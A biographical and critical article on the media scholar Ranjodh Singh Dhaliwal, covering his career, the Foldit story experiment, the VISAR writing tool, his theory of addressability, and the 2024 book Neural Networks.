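# Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal: career and writings on computation and artificial intelligence

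## Training, posts and collaborators, 2009 to 2026

Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal is a scholar of media, science and technology who trained first as a computer scientist. Since September 2024 he has been professor of digital humanities at the University of Basel, with a focus on artificial intelligence and media studies. Digital humanities began as the use of computers in humanities research and now also includes the study of computing by humanities scholars. He is best known for "On Addressability, or What Even Is Computation?", a prize-winning 2022 essay, and for *Neural Networks* (2024), a book he wrote with Théo Lepage-Richer and Lucy Suchman. More recently he has written about how scholars should criticise generative AI, and he also builds software.

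His work draws on several fields. Media theory is the study of how the technical means of storing, sending and showing things shape what people can know and do. A media theorist may write a book about filing cards as a tool, with little about what people wrote on them. Science and technology studies (STS) examines science and technology as social activities, especially how people come to accept a fact or a machine. Critical AI studies, a newer and looser field, covers humanities and social science research on the assumptions, politics and effects of AI systems. Much of that research concerns neural networks, which are computer models made of many simple weighted units. They learn patterns from data, roughly by adjusting the weights until the output fits the examples. Neural networks are named after the nerve cells of the brain, and Dhaliwal has been writing about that borrowing since he was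 a student.

### From Indore to Basel

According to his CV, Dhaliwal studied computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology Indore from 2009 to 2013 for a BTech, an Indian engineering degree. He spent the following year at the University of Chicago as a "graduate student at large", studying English, according to *Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal*, a Freie Universität Berlin profile from a summer school he attended in 2018.

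In 2015 he began a PhD in English at the University of California, Davis, with STS as a formal second field. Colin Milburn, who studies science fiction and video games alongside the sciences, chaired his committee. The other members were the historian of science Timothy Lenoir, the anthropologist Joseph Dumit and N. Katherine Hayles, a literary critic who has written on computing since the 1990s. He finished his dissertation, *Rendering the Computer*, in 2021. It is about how political and cultural ideas become built into hardware and software.

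Neural networks were a side project for him at that stage. At the Berlin summer school he presented a study that traced the idea of networked neurons from the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal in the early twentieth century, through science fiction writers, computer scientists and artists, to the AI boom of the 2010s. The book on the subject came out six years later.

Dhaliwal was a visiting fellow in 2020 at the University of Siegen in Germany, where the German Research Foundation funds a research centre called "Media of Cooperation". In 2023 he held a short senior fellowship at the Bauhaus-Universität Weimar, with a group that studies cultural techniques. These are basic practices, such as counting, mapping or numbering houses, that produce distinctions a culture then takes for granted. The idea comes from German media theory and is important to his account of computing.

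Between those two stays, he held his first permanent post, teaching English at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana from 2021 to 2024. He also held the Ruth and Paul Idzik Collegiate Chair in Digital Scholarship. The University of Notre Dame's *Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal* gives his rank as collegiate assistant professor. In 2022 he received a second appointment, in film, television and theatre. He also started Life in Pixels there, a series of conversations on living with computing, mostly between media scholars, literary critics and historians of science. Guests included Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, Lorraine Daston and Geert Lovink.

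Basel's University Council then elected him full professor of digital humanities. The University of Basel's announcement, *New Professor of Digital Humanities with a focal area of Artificial Intelligence*, gave his start date as 1 September 2024, three years after his doctorate. He also directs the university's Digital Humanities Laboratory. His University of Basel staff page, *Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal*, lists his current research topics as small-scale interpretable AI, video game design for an economy that does not grow, the folklore of programmers, the aesthetics of embarrassing memes, and financial instruments in thirteenth-century Mongolia.

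The same page calls him an incoming president of the Society for Literature, Science, and the Arts (SLSA), an association of about 600 scholars and artists based in the United States. This is accurate, but the presidency is still some way off. Members elect a second vice-president, who serves two years in that office, two as first vice-president and then two as president. Dhaliwal had run the society's social media for four years when he stood for election in early 2024. In his statement in the society's newsletter, *Decodings Winter 2024 (revised March edition)* (2024), he promised more mentoring for graduate students, closer ties with neighbouring associations and a more diverse membership. He won, and SLSA's *Decodings Summer 2024 (July edition)* (2024) gives his term as second vice-president as fall 2024 to fall 2026.

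SLSA's *Decodings Summer 2026* (2026) lists him as still in that office and names Paula Leverage of Purdue University as his successor. New SLSA officers take up their posts at the fall conference, so he should have become first vice-president in fall 2026, and the presidency would follow in fall 2028.

### Foldit, VISAR and a course on generative AI

Dhaliwal's longest software project was an attempt to add a story to Foldit, a game online since 2008 in which players fold simulated proteins into stable shapes. Some of its puzzles are live research problems, and its players once helped solve the structure of a monkey virus enzyme in three weeks, after it had gone unsolved for more than ten years. But the game is hard to learn, and developers of such "citizen science" games often struggle to keep people playing long enough to become useful. From 2017 to 2021 Dhaliwal was lead developer at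 Davis on the project, which was funded by the US National Science Foundation and aimed to find out whether a story would help. He stayed on as a developer and researcher until 2023.

The result was *Foldit: First Contact*. ModLab, the Davis laboratory behind the project, credits Dhaliwal as both a writer and a programmer on its project page, *Foldit*. The team set a comic book around twenty-two tutorial levels, and players had to click through its pages between puzzles. In the story, animals and plants around the world begin to change, apparently because of the shapes of their proteins. A recruit named Octavia Ripley joins a team that studies the problem with an AI system called AMINA. The strange proteins turn out to be messages from intelligent machines in space, whose own technology is made of synthetic meat and who have mistaken computers for Earth's dominant form of life.

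In *Wrapped in Story* (2023), Miller, Buse and colleagues tested the comic on new players between May and August 2022. They randomly assigned 1,695 people to the ordinary game or the version with the story, then removed 408, mainly people with damaged logs or who never reached the first level. This left 547 story players and 740 controls. The researchers expected players with the story to get further through the tutorial and spend more time on the game overall. The averages are below; *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the story had no effect.

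| | With story | Without story | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial levels completed | 9.16 | 8.24 | 0.106 |
| Minutes in the tutorial | 49.3 | 35.3 | below 0.001 |
| Minutes on research puzzles | 8.5 | 3.4 | 0.986 |
| Minutes in the whole game | 65.8 | 57.3 | 0.608 |

The team acknowledged that the first hypothesis failed. They count the second as a success because of the fourteen extra minutes in the tutorial. That seems generous, since the hypothesis was about the whole game, where the difference could easily be due to chance. They also attribute the extra tutorial time largely to reading the comic, although by their own averages reading took 6.2 of the fourteen minutes and the puzzles took the rest.

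They emphasize one subgroup, the players who tried Foldit's Education levels, and suspect that most of them were students with a class assignment. In this group, story players spent an average of 53 minutes on research puzzles and controls spent 7. The effect would be impressive if it held up, but the subgroup had only 62 players with the story and 138 without. The standard deviation among the 62 was more than 300 minutes, so a few very keen people could account for most of the gap. A smaller share of story players had entered Education mode in the first place (11% against 19%), so these are no longer two randomly assigned groups.

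Only five people who finished the story answered the closing survey, and all five said they had kept going partly to find out what happened. The safest conclusion is that players will put up with a science fiction comic, and some enjoy it, without any loss of progress. It is still unclear whether the comic leads more of them to contribute to research. The paper won a Best Paper Award at the 2023 Foundations of Digital Games conference.

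Dhaliwal had a smaller part in VISAR, an AI assistant for planning argumentative essays. He was the project's advisor and the third of four authors on the paper. *VISAR* (Zhang, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a program in which a writer starts by typing a claim, such as that universities should require students to take courses outside their field. The program sends the claim to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, and offers a list of broad aspects to discuss. The writer picks some, gets a list of specific points under each, picks again, and can then ask for draft paragraphs. The writer can also rearrange the argument by dragging parts of a tree diagram shown beside the text.

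VISAR also suggests counterarguments, logical fallacies and kinds of supporting evidence for any passage the writer selects. The team took this division partly from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed an argument as a claim, the data behind it, the "warrant" that connects the two, and the rebuttals it has to answer. The team intended the drafts to show the writer whether a plan would work as prose, not to be used in a finished essay. They expected a draft to be right in form but unreliable in its facts.

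Zhang and colleagues also argue in the paper that a chat window is the wrong interface for a task like this, because writers keep more control and see more of what the system is doing when they can work directly with the parts of an argument.

They recruited twelve students from one selective American university to test the program. Eight called themselves advanced or expert writers. Each student had twenty minutes to plan each of three essays, one in a plain text editor, one in an editor with GPT-3.5-turbo attached, and one in VISAR, in a balanced order. The students rated VISAR above both alternatives for generating points, organising them and checking the outline, but below both for ease of use.

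In interviews, one student worried that the program took away control over the direction of the writing. Another asked for supporting evidence and got only a statement that scientific research on the point existed. The drafts were often repetitive and robotic in tone, though most of the students still found them helpful for improving a plan. The ratings and interviews are evidence of what twelve capable writers thought of the tool, but they cannot establish whether the writers' essays improved.

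At the same time, Dhaliwal and his Notre Dame colleague John Behrens were teaching a course called "Generative AI in the Wild". They gave it in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and again that autumn. In 2025 they and A. Orchard wrote up the course as *Two Years "in the Wild"*, which is listed among the University of Basel's *Digital Humanities* publications. In the subtitle, they call it a multidisciplinary approach to teaching generative AI, which fits the pairing of VISAR's advisor with a department of English.

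### Collaborators

Katherine Buse appears most often among Dhaliwal's collaborators. They organised a reading group on game studies at Davis in 2016 and 2017, and later a working group on science fiction and STS. Both wrote for *First Contact*, and Buse also drew some of the artwork. In 2024 they published a chapter on moving between fiction, simulation and code in the Foldit project.

Several of his other collaborations began with a conference panel or symposium, and a publication followed two to five years later. Dhaliwal and Théo Lepage-Richer organised a panel on neural networks in 2019 and another in 2021 on the old habit of calling computers brains. Their book, written with Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, appeared in 2024. Dhaliwal and Fabian Offert, who works in digital humanities, ran a set of panels on methods in AI studies at the 2022 SLSA conference and wrote a paper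 on the method of critical AI studies in 2024.

Dhaliwal and Mal Ahern, a scholar of film and media, held a roundtable in 2022 on images and the structures behind them. In 2025 they introduced a group of short essays on visual production in the *Journal of Cinema and Media Studies*, including one by Dhaliwal on race and computational photography. Markus Krajewski, a media historian at Basel, spoke at a symposium that Dhaliwal organised at Notre Dame in 2022, and the two became colleagues in 2024. In July 2025 they wrote an article about the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek for the German daily *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*.

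## What a computer is: addresses, rendering, labour and chips

Dhaliwal's theory of computing goes back to his Davis dissertation, *Rendering the Computer: A Political Diagrammatology of Technology*. A diagrammatology is a study of diagrams, in this case the plans, maps, graphs and sketches that people make when developing a machine. He argued that political ideas enter computers partly through these diagrams.

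### Rendering

In computer graphics, to render is to produce an image from data. In *Rendering*, his summary of the project for the University of California Humanities Research Institute, Dhaliwal applies the word whenever a virtual object becomes an actual one, as when a picture appears on a screen or a computer is built from a plan.

He opens in 1822, when people were arguing about how to "render" Charles Babbage's plans for the difference engine, a machine that would calculate mathematical tables by repeated addition. He then turns to 1975, when the thing to render was the Utah teapot. Martin Newell, a researcher at the University of Utah, had described a teapot as a set of curved surfaces, and other programmers adopted it as a standard test object. To draw it, a program works out which surfaces a viewer would see from a given point, how the light falls on them and what colour each pixel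 should have. Somebody has to choose the viewpoint, the lighting and the level of detail. The shape is not an exact copy either, as the standard digital teapot is noticeably squatter than the real one.

Dhaliwal argues that ideas about race, class and gender become hard-coded in both the architecture of computers and the pictures they produce, and that computers then carry those ideas back into culture. He drew on company and government archives, trade literature, oral histories and conference proceedings. He had a grant to visit the Hagley Museum and Library, a business archive in Delaware, but the pandemic prevented the visit.

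The thesis is easier to defend for pictures than for processor architecture. A face in a video game can plainly reflect its designers' ideas about race. A processor's layout also has to satisfy limits on heat, cost and speed, so to support the thesis, a historian would need to find a point where engineers rejected a workable alternative for non-technical reasons.

A graphics processor performs the same simple operation on many numbers at once, while a central processor performs a few complicated operations in quick succession. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 has just over two million pixels, and one short program can work out the colour of each. Neural networks need similar arithmetic on huge arrays of numbers, so chips made for games came to be used to train AI. In May 2023 Dhaliwal lectured at the University of Chicago on "Parallelism and the Politics of Rendering". Gansky cites Dhaliwal's work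 from 2021 in *Do Graphics Processing Units Have Politics?*, a project that follows these chips through machine learning, cryptocurrency and 3D graphics.

The dissertation became a book project, *Rendering*, and the plan shifted towards hardware. In 2023 Dhaliwal described opening up a computer, taking out the processor, memory stick, graphics card and fan, and asking what each part replaces or changes in the outside world, socially and politically as well as technically. He gave this account in a Notre Dame profile, *Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal, professor of digital scholarship and English, explores ethical implications* (Hendricks, 2023). The subtitle was then still "A Political Diagrammatology of Computation". By early 2024 it was "A Political Anatomy of Computation", which suits the new method better, and Dhaliwal listed the book as near completion. It has probably not come out yet, since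 the University of Basel's list of his publications includes work from as late as January 2026 but not the book.

### Why "digital" is the wrong word

Dhaliwal developed his theory of addresses alongside his dissertation, and an early version of his essay *On Addressability, or What Even Is Computation?* (2022) won a student prize in 2020. He begins the essay by objecting that critics of technology tend to use "digital" and "computational" interchangeably, which he thinks hides what computers have in common with each other and with older institutions.

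Being digital is different from computing. A printed phone number is digital in the sense that it consists of digits, but it computes nothing, while an analogue computer computes without digits. In a simple electronic analogue computer, a voltage might represent a car's speed, doubling when the speed doubles. A digital computer would store the speed as a numeral.

The word "digital" once had a much narrower meaning. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *Defining Digitalities I*, traces it to machines that represented numbers. It did not at first cover automatic looms or musical boxes, although their patterns are also made of separate, countable steps. Corey Maley, a philosopher who has written on the subject for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, points out that some analogue computers also used discrete values, so the difference between digital and analogue is not simply one between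 stepped and smooth values.

Dhaliwal counts three modes of computing: analogue, digital and quantum. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. The list is slightly awkward, because analogue and digital are ways of representing quantities while "quantum" refers to the physics of the device, and some quantum machines are analogue. But he can still ask what these machines share if they all compute.

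### A house number and a memory cell

His answer is addressability, the ability to identify and reach a thing or person through an assigned location. He takes the term from computer science and extends it to postal and civic addresses.

Suppose a computer has eight memory cells, numbered 0 to 7. Three binary digits are enough to number them, since 2³ = 8, and cell 5 has the address 101. When the processor sends out 101, a circuit called a decoder switches on only the line to cell 5. The processor reads the number stored there, 72, and can then replace it with 19 without changing the cell's address.

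A postal worker with a letter for 5 Mill Lane does something similar. The worker can find the house by its number without knowing who lives there, and the house is still number 5 if one family moves out and another moves in. In both cases the place has an identity separate from whatever occupies it, and anyone who knows the numbering system can go directly to it.

A memory cell can hold the address of another cell, which programmers call a pointer. If cell 5 holds the number 2, a program can go on to cell 2 for the value it wants, much as a note on the door of number 5 might redirect the post to number 2. Summer of Protocols' *Addressable Space* compares pointers to floor and apartment numbers. A lift button marked 14 may not lead to the fourteenth floor slab, for example if the builders skipped 13, but it works as long as it takes people to the right place.

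A memory cell holds exactly one value at a time, and that value cannot act on its own, whereas people share houses, move without telling anyone and refuse to open the door. People can also become known by their addresses. A computer scientist at the University of Illinois recalls a street of student apartments where neighbours talked about "the people in 492", and compares this with programming languages that refer to values by numbered location.

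### From addresses to subjects

In 1770 officials of the Habsburg empire began numbering houses across much of its territory so that the army could find men to conscript. Recruiters had often needed local people to tell them who lived where, but house numbers let a stranger find the men from a list.

Dhaliwal traces addressability to the origins of what he calls the modern disciplinary state. The term "disciplinary" comes from Michel Foucault, who described how barracks, schools and prisons began to give each person a fixed place where an official could check on them. Dhaliwal treats the address as a cultural technique that produces individuals whom an institution can tell apart. On this view, computing belongs to a long history of states and cities, of which today's digital technology is only a part.

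He ends with interpellation, an idea from the French Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser. In Althusser's example, a police officer calls out "Hey, you there!" in the street. Someone turns round, and by turning accepts that the call was meant for them. Althusser thought that people become subjects in this way, both as people who act and as people under an authority. To address someone can mean to speak to them or to write down where they live, and sending an official letter does both. A resident who recognises their name on a tax demand has also responded to a call.

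The parallel works for residents and users with accounts but not for memory cells, because Althusser's account depends on recognition and a cell does not recognise itself in the signal 101. Computing can therefore be linked to interpellation only through the people whom institutions reach by computer. Dhaliwal calls computation as a whole a "multiscalar assemblage of political techniken", which means roughly a collection of political techniques that work at many scales at once. This description covers both memory cells and citizens, and risks making them seem more alike than they are.

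Between December 2022 and September 2023, Dhaliwal gave five talks on addresses, in New York, Los Angeles, Weimar, Indore and Patiala. The editors of a German collection on cultural techniques also asked to publish a translation of the essay.

### Whether all computation needs addresses

Dhaliwal calls addressability "one of the core operational logics for all computation". "One of" allows for other logics, so this is not a complete definition of computing. Addresses alone would not be enough for one, since a postal service has them and most people would not call it a computer. But the claim covers "all computation", and there are counterexamples in each of his three modes.

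The differential analyser, which Vannevar Bush and his colleagues completed at MIT in 1931, was an analogue computer that solved equations with rotating shafts. Each shaft's rotation represented a variable, and operators set up a problem by connecting the shafts with gears. The machine had no numbered memory and performed no lookups. Dhaliwal could reply that the operators had to know which shaft was which, but a plumber also has to know which pipe is which, so such a broad definition of addressability would do little to distinguish computers from other systems.

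Digital computing has a more famous exception in Alan Turing's abstract machine of 1936, which is still the standard model of what a computer can do in principle. It reads one square of a tape at a time and then moves one square left or right, so it cannot go straight to square 5,000 by its number. Given enough tape and time, it can still compute anything that a computer with numbered memory can. Addresses are therefore not necessary for computing, though they make computers much faster and easier to program, which is a good reason to think them important.

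The quantum case is more favourable to him. In some quantum computers the qubits are single charged atoms, and physicists aim a laser at one atom at a time, which they call "individual addressing". Memory with addresses in the full sense came later. In *A bucket-brigade quantum random access memory* (2026), physicists demonstrated a memory that takes quantum addresses and returns data in superposition, so one request can concern several locations at once. In one proposed model of quantum computing, each operation also stores the addresses of the operations that follow it. The usual model has fixed connections instead, and quantum computers were running algorithms long before anyone demonstrated such a memory.

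So the theory best fits computers that have numbered memory or belong to a network, as nearly all computers in use do. As a claim about computation in general, it is either false or too loose to be much help. Its historical part is largely unaffected, because house numbers and memory addresses could still share a history even if Turing's tape isn't part of it.

Other scholars seem to have borrowed the idea without disputing it in print. On the podcast High Theory, the media historian Bernard Dionysius Geoghegan describes computer graphics as "techniques of addressing" and credits Dhaliwal with the phrase. Geoghegan's examples include sea charts and radar, where a position on a grid lets someone steer towards a thing or shoot at it. The phrase connects Dhaliwal's two main ideas, addressing and rendering, because a computer must give a point a location before rendering it on a screen.

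### The little worker in the machine

The rendering project and the essay on addresses deal with how people design and organise computers. In *The Cyber-Homunculus*, Dhaliwal (2022) asks who people imagine doing the work inside them. A homunculus is a tiny person, and philosophers use the word for a bad explanation of the mind in which such a person sits in the head and does the seeing and thinking. Dhaliwal finds a similar figure in about 150 years of talk about machines, "a tiny science-fictional subject laboring underneath the machinic hood". He traces it through the Mechanical Turk and Maxwell's demon.

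The Mechanical Turk was a fake chess-playing machine that Wolfgang von Kempelen presented at the Habsburg court in 1770, the same year that officials there began numbering houses. A figure in Ottoman dress appeared to play by clockwork, while a human player hid in the cabinet below. Dhaliwal dates the machine to the nineteenth century, when it toured the United States, but it was an eighteenth-century device. In 2005 Amazon named a website after the Turk, where businesses pay people to do small tasks that computers do badly. According to Cabinet's *Inside the Mechanical Turk*, Amazon advertises the service as access to an on-demand workforce. A customer can send a batch of images and get back labels without dealing with the people who wrote them.

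In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a "very observant and neat fingered being", now called Maxwell's demon, at a small door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, so one chamber grows hot and the other cold, apparently without any work. This would break the second law of thermodynamics. The usual solution, from the physicists Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett, is that the demon must keep records and eventually erase them. Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. That is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, which is enough to preserve the law. The sorting had seemed to need no work because nobody had counted the record-keeping. Programmers at MIT later borrowed the name for "daemons", programs that run unseen in the background.

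Dhaliwal connects these figures with racial capitalism, the theory that capitalism has depended on racial hierarchy from the start. He argues that the practices of dividing work into tiny pieces, transferring those pieces to machines and sending them to workers elsewhere have tangled origins. Relations of race and class then reappear in miniature inside the computer, where people value labour and at the same time make it disappear.

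The Turk supports this well. Its makers hid a real worker behind a costume that European audiences found exotic, and Amazon chose the name knowing the story. The demon supports it less well. It shows that scientists find it natural to picture a small, skilled servant at work in a physical process, but it had no costume and nobody was inside. Because neither case is a design for a working computer, they are good evidence of how people have talked about automatic work but weaker evidence that race shaped any particular machine. Stronger evidence would be a design document showing that the picture of the little worker changed an engineer's decision.

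He returned to the subject in a chapter for *Informatics of Domination*, a collection named after a chart by the feminist theorist Donna Haraway. Her chart pairs older forms of power with newer ones, such as the "organic division of labour" and the "cybernetics of labour". Dhaliwal added a third stage, the "inorganic division of labor".

### Chips, law and the fear of Asia

Dhaliwal moved from the inside of the computer to its supply chain in "The Legality of Logistics: On Techno-Orientalism and Geopolitics in Semiconductor Production". He had proposed the article as "Law and Logistics: Influencing Semiconductor Production, in three acts" for a special issue on the history of computing and logistics. It came out in December 2025 in a different special issue of *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing*, "Automation by Design". According to Yost (2025), one of the guest editors, that issue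 also had articles on the timber industry, office programming and the punched-card machines used in the Greek census of 1920.

The media scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins introduced the term "techno-orientalism" in the 1990s, when many Americans and Europeans feared that Japan would overtake them. It refers to a picture of Asian countries as technically brilliant but cold, machine-like and threatening. Dhaliwal's title links that picture to law and the movement of goods. It doesn't specify which laws he means, but at least two episodes in the chip trade fit.

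In 1986 the United States and Japan signed an agreement on semiconductors. The United States suspended its cases against Japanese memory-chip makers, which it accused of selling below cost, and Japan agreed to monitor the prices of its chip exports, including those to other countries. Japan described this as "administrative guidance", which was not legally binding. The European Community complained, and in 1988 an international trade panel found that the guidance had nonetheless pressed companies to restrict exports and raise prices abroad, which violated world trade rules.

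More recently, the United States passed the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to bring chip production home. Kim (2025), in *Chip Security*, puts the federal funding at $53 billion and the private investment that followed at $450 billion. American officials justified the law on national security grounds, especially the country's dependence on chips made in China. China retaliated, and other governments joined a subsidy race that Kim values at $380 billion.

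Japan was an American ally in 1986 and China is a rival, yet in both periods American politicians spoke of an Asian industry as a danger to the country. This suggests that prejudice produced the policy but does not prove it. Kim also describes real risks in the supply chain, and a government could worry about those without any orientalism. A better test would be to see whether American officials used the same remedies and language when a European supplier posed a similar risk.

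## The book "Neural Networks", 2024

While studying the politics of processors and memory, Dhaliwal was also working on the old comparison between computers and brains. In *Neural Networks*, Dhaliwal, Lepage-Richer and Suchman (2024) argue that particular people and institutions built and maintained the link between artificial networks and brains, rather than simply discovering it. They doubt that a neuron really works like a weighted unit in a program, but they spend little time on that question. They mainly ask how this comparison became the usual way to think about intelligence in both people and machines.

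*Neural Networks* came out in April 2024. It is a short book, with a joint introduction and one chapter by each author.

### One network, several drawings

Their simplest evidence is a page from a 1961 report by Frank Rosenblatt, the American psychologist who built an early neural network called the perceptron. Rosenblatt drew the same network in three ways. Dhaliwal and colleagues add that one could equally represent it as a series of matrices (grids of numbers), a set diagram, or something like a decision tree with weighted branches.

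A network with three inputs and two output units is usually drawn with six lines from inputs to outputs, each with a weight. Suppose the weights into the first unit are 2, −1 and 1, and the weights into the second are −1, 3 and 0. A matrix with the rows (2, −1, 1) and (−1, 3, 0) contains the same information. If the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the first unit's sum is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 and the second's is −1 + 0 + 0 = −1. If a unit switches on when its sum is above zero, only the first one does. The arithmetic would be the same if the network were drawn as a set diagram or a tree, though either would look quite different.

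Networks with several layers also need a step like the on-off rule between layers, because the product of two matrices is just another matrix and the extra layers would otherwise add nothing. That step can also be described without referring to nerve cells. The point was already familiar in statistics. In *Comment*, a response to a paper on the links between neural networks and statistical methods, Bienenstock and Geman (1994) called the most popular neural networks "not really new".

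This shows that the comparison with the brain is optional, though it may still be useful. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based a pattern-recognition network on research into the visual cortex of cats, a design that might not have occurred to an engineer who thought of networks only as matrices. It became a forerunner of the networks that later dominated image recognition.

*Neural Networks* also objects to treating neural networks as universal machines. In 1989 Kurt Hornik and two colleagues proved that a network with enough units can approximate practically any function, and many people took this as a sign that networks capture the essence of whatever they model. The book attributes their success to their malleability instead. The mathematics supports this view, since polynomials can also approximate any continuous function over a limited range but aren't considered models of the mind. The theorem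 also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights.

Dhaliwal and his co-authors call their attitude toward neural networks ambivalence, meaning that they do not decide in advance whether to admire or condemn the networks. Scientists and engineers depend on neural networks, but scholars have heavily criticised the ideas about intelligence that come with them. Dhaliwal and his co-authors borrow the term from the media theorist Patrick Jagoda, for whom ambivalence means slowing down and staying with a compromised situation. They insist that someone can be ambivalent in this sense and still have a political position.

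### The coauthors' chapters

In his chapter, Lepage-Richer condemns more than he admires. He follows neural networks through three periods and finds people using them to manage other people in each. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who had served as an army doctor in colonial Cuba, attributed supposed racial differences in intelligence to the connections between nerve cells. Warren McCulloch, the psychiatrist who co-wrote the first mathematical model of neural networks in 1943, later ran a trial of electroshock on twenty-five patients with schizophrenia. From the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton developed neural networks in Canada with public money, while officials hoped that AI would reduce the government's reliance on skilled staff. Lepage-Richer groups such techniques as "neural media", which spread a technological picture of human biology and society. His evidence for the first two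 cases is what the men wrote and did. For the Canadian case he relies more on a resemblance between Hinton's networks and the institute that funded him, which was organised as a network of researchers. That resemblance does not show that either shaped the other.

Suchman examines how two Toronto researchers respond when the comparison between brain and computer fails. In a 2019 interview, Hinton first said that neural networks were designed to work like the brain. When the interviewer pressed him on a technique unlike anything known in the brain, he called them "neuro-inspired, not a neural model". The neuroscientist Gillian Einstein responded to the limits of her methods by widening her research. To study how female genital cutting affects the nervous system, she worked with fourteen Somali-Canadian women and treated brain, body and society as affecting one another. Suchman also relies on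 a list by the AI critic Gary Marcus of things neural networks could not do. Later networks can do much of what is on that list, but her comparison of Hinton and Einstein doesn't depend on it.

### Parascientific media

Dhaliwal's own chapter is about where scientists think when they are "off duty". He uses the term "parascientific media" for the media that surround formal research materials such as laboratory notes, code and journal articles. These media include scientists' science fiction, advice books, online courses, press interviews, slides and even grant applications.

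Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin introduced the term in 2011 in a study of a dispute about nanotechnology. They were interested in publications that intervene in how technical knowledge spreads. Dhaliwal extends the term to works that may not mention the science at all. He is also more interested in what happens after a dispute, when the winners still have to convince a wider public. In his account, scientists use these media to persuade other people and to work through their own ideas.

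### Ramón y Cajal as Doctor Bacteria

The first of his two cases begins with a stain. In 1873 the Italian physician Camillo Golgi found that if he soaked thin slices of brain in potassium dichromate and then in silver nitrate, some of the nerve cells turned black and their branches stood out. He concluded that the nervous system was one continuous network. Ramón y Cajal used the same stain and in 1888 argued that the brain consists of separate cells, which we now call neurons. (So the word "network" originally belonged to the losing side.)

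Neither man could settle the question by observation, because the gap between two neurons is typically about 20 nanometres wide, roughly a tenth of what an ordinary light microscope can resolve. Conclusive images came only in 1955, long after most scientists had sided with Cajal. *Neural Networks* attributes his success partly to his demonstrations abroad, his international contacts and his standing as a professional scientist.

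Cajal also wrote science fiction, in 1885 and 1886. In "The Corrected Pessimist", a scientist named Juan Fernández has failed to win a university chair, as Cajal had. A spirit of science makes his eyes magnify like a microscope for one year. He is horrified by what he sees in the air and on the face of the woman he loves. Then he uses his sight for research and discovers the germs that cause several diseases, but nobody believes him. In another story, a bacteriologist suspects his wife of an affair with his laboratory assistant. He infects the assistant with bovine tuberculosis, waits to see whether his wife catches it, and writes up the results for a journal.

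Cajal showed the stories to people privately but did not publish them until 1905, under the name "Doctor Bacteria". By then his theory was gaining general acceptance, and a year later he and Golgi shared a Nobel Prize. Dhaliwal therefore thinks Cajal wrote the stories to explore seeing, evidence and belief rather than to recruit allies in the dispute. He thinks publishing them then helped consolidate a position that was already winning.

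It is hard to see how the stories could have helped Cajal work through his side of the argument about neurons, because he wrote them before he first saw Golgi's stain in 1887. In 1885 he was dealing with a cholera epidemic, and the plots Dhaliwal retells are about germs and lenses. These plots are good evidence that Cajal was thinking about how a scientist gets others to trust what he sees, which did matter later. He may also have revised the stories before 1905, and comparing them with early drafts would help if any survive.

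Dhaliwal gives no figures for how many people read the stories, and without some idea of their readership it is hard to say that they consolidated anything. His better example is Cajal's *Advice for a Young Investigator*, first published in 1897. It still sells well, and at a neuroscience graduation ceremony Dhaliwal found that people give it to new graduates.

### Andrew Ng and Coursera

The second case comes from a long dispute within AI between symbolists, who build AI out of explicit rules and symbols, and connectionists, who build networks that learn from examples. To tell cats from dogs in photographs, a symbolist might write rules about ears and muzzles. A connectionist would show a network thousands of labelled photographs and let it adjust its weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes finding the right weights for a task as the central goal of connectionist research.

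In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured the symbolic approach, published a book on the limits of perceptrons. One of these limits can be proved in a few lines. Suppose a single unit should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It multiplies the inputs by the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and switches on if the total is above a threshold *t*.

- With both inputs at 0 the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* cannot be negative.
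- With one input at 1 the unit must switch on, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*.
- With both inputs at 1 the total is *w*₁ + *w*₂, which is greater than 2*t* and therefore greater than *t*. The unit switches on when it should stay off.

An extra layer of units solves this, but researchers needed a practical way to train it. In 1986, Hinton and two colleagues popularised one called backpropagation. It compares the network's output with the right answer and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error. It then changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. Neural networks became popular again, fell out of favour in the 1990s and returned for good around 2012.

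Andrew Ng helped bring them back. He taught machine learning at Stanford and in 2011 co-founded Google Brain, a research group at Google. His machine learning class went online that October, and in 2012 he and his colleague Daphne Koller launched Coursera, a company that offers university courses online. Its popular courses regularly attracted more than 100,000 students each.

Dhaliwal argues that Ng's teaching and his research became famous together. Magazine profiles described him by turns as a popular lecturer, a Google scientist and a champion of neural networks, and one in *Forbes* presented Minsky as the old opponent. Ng had also promoted graphics processors for training networks when this was still controversial. According to Dhaliwal, Ng's courses first presented machine learning as a settled subject, then led students to equate it with AI and AI with neural networks.

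The syllabus fits this account rather badly. Neural networks took up two of the eleven weeks in the version of Ng's machine learning course that Coursera offered for about a decade, and most of the rest covered other ways of learning from data. Another online course that autumn, by the Stanford teachers Sebastian Thrun and Peter Norvig, attracted about 160,000 people and covered logic and planning, which are symbolist subjects.

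By 2010, neural networks competed in image recognition mainly with other statistical methods that learned from examples, so a division into two camps is also too simple for this period. A student could have finished Ng's course with no loyalty to connectionism.

### How a medium changes a scientist's thinking

In Dhaliwal's account, the medium first restricts what the scientist can say. An argument on slides has to be split into short points in a fixed order, and a science fiction story may have no room for a chemical formula, so the scientist has to decide what to leave out. The same limits can then lead to new ideas. An online course needs quiz questions, for example, so a teacher of machine learning has to think harder about what to give the students and what they should infer. Cajal had to make similar choices when he drew a neuron, since he could show or omit whatever was near it.

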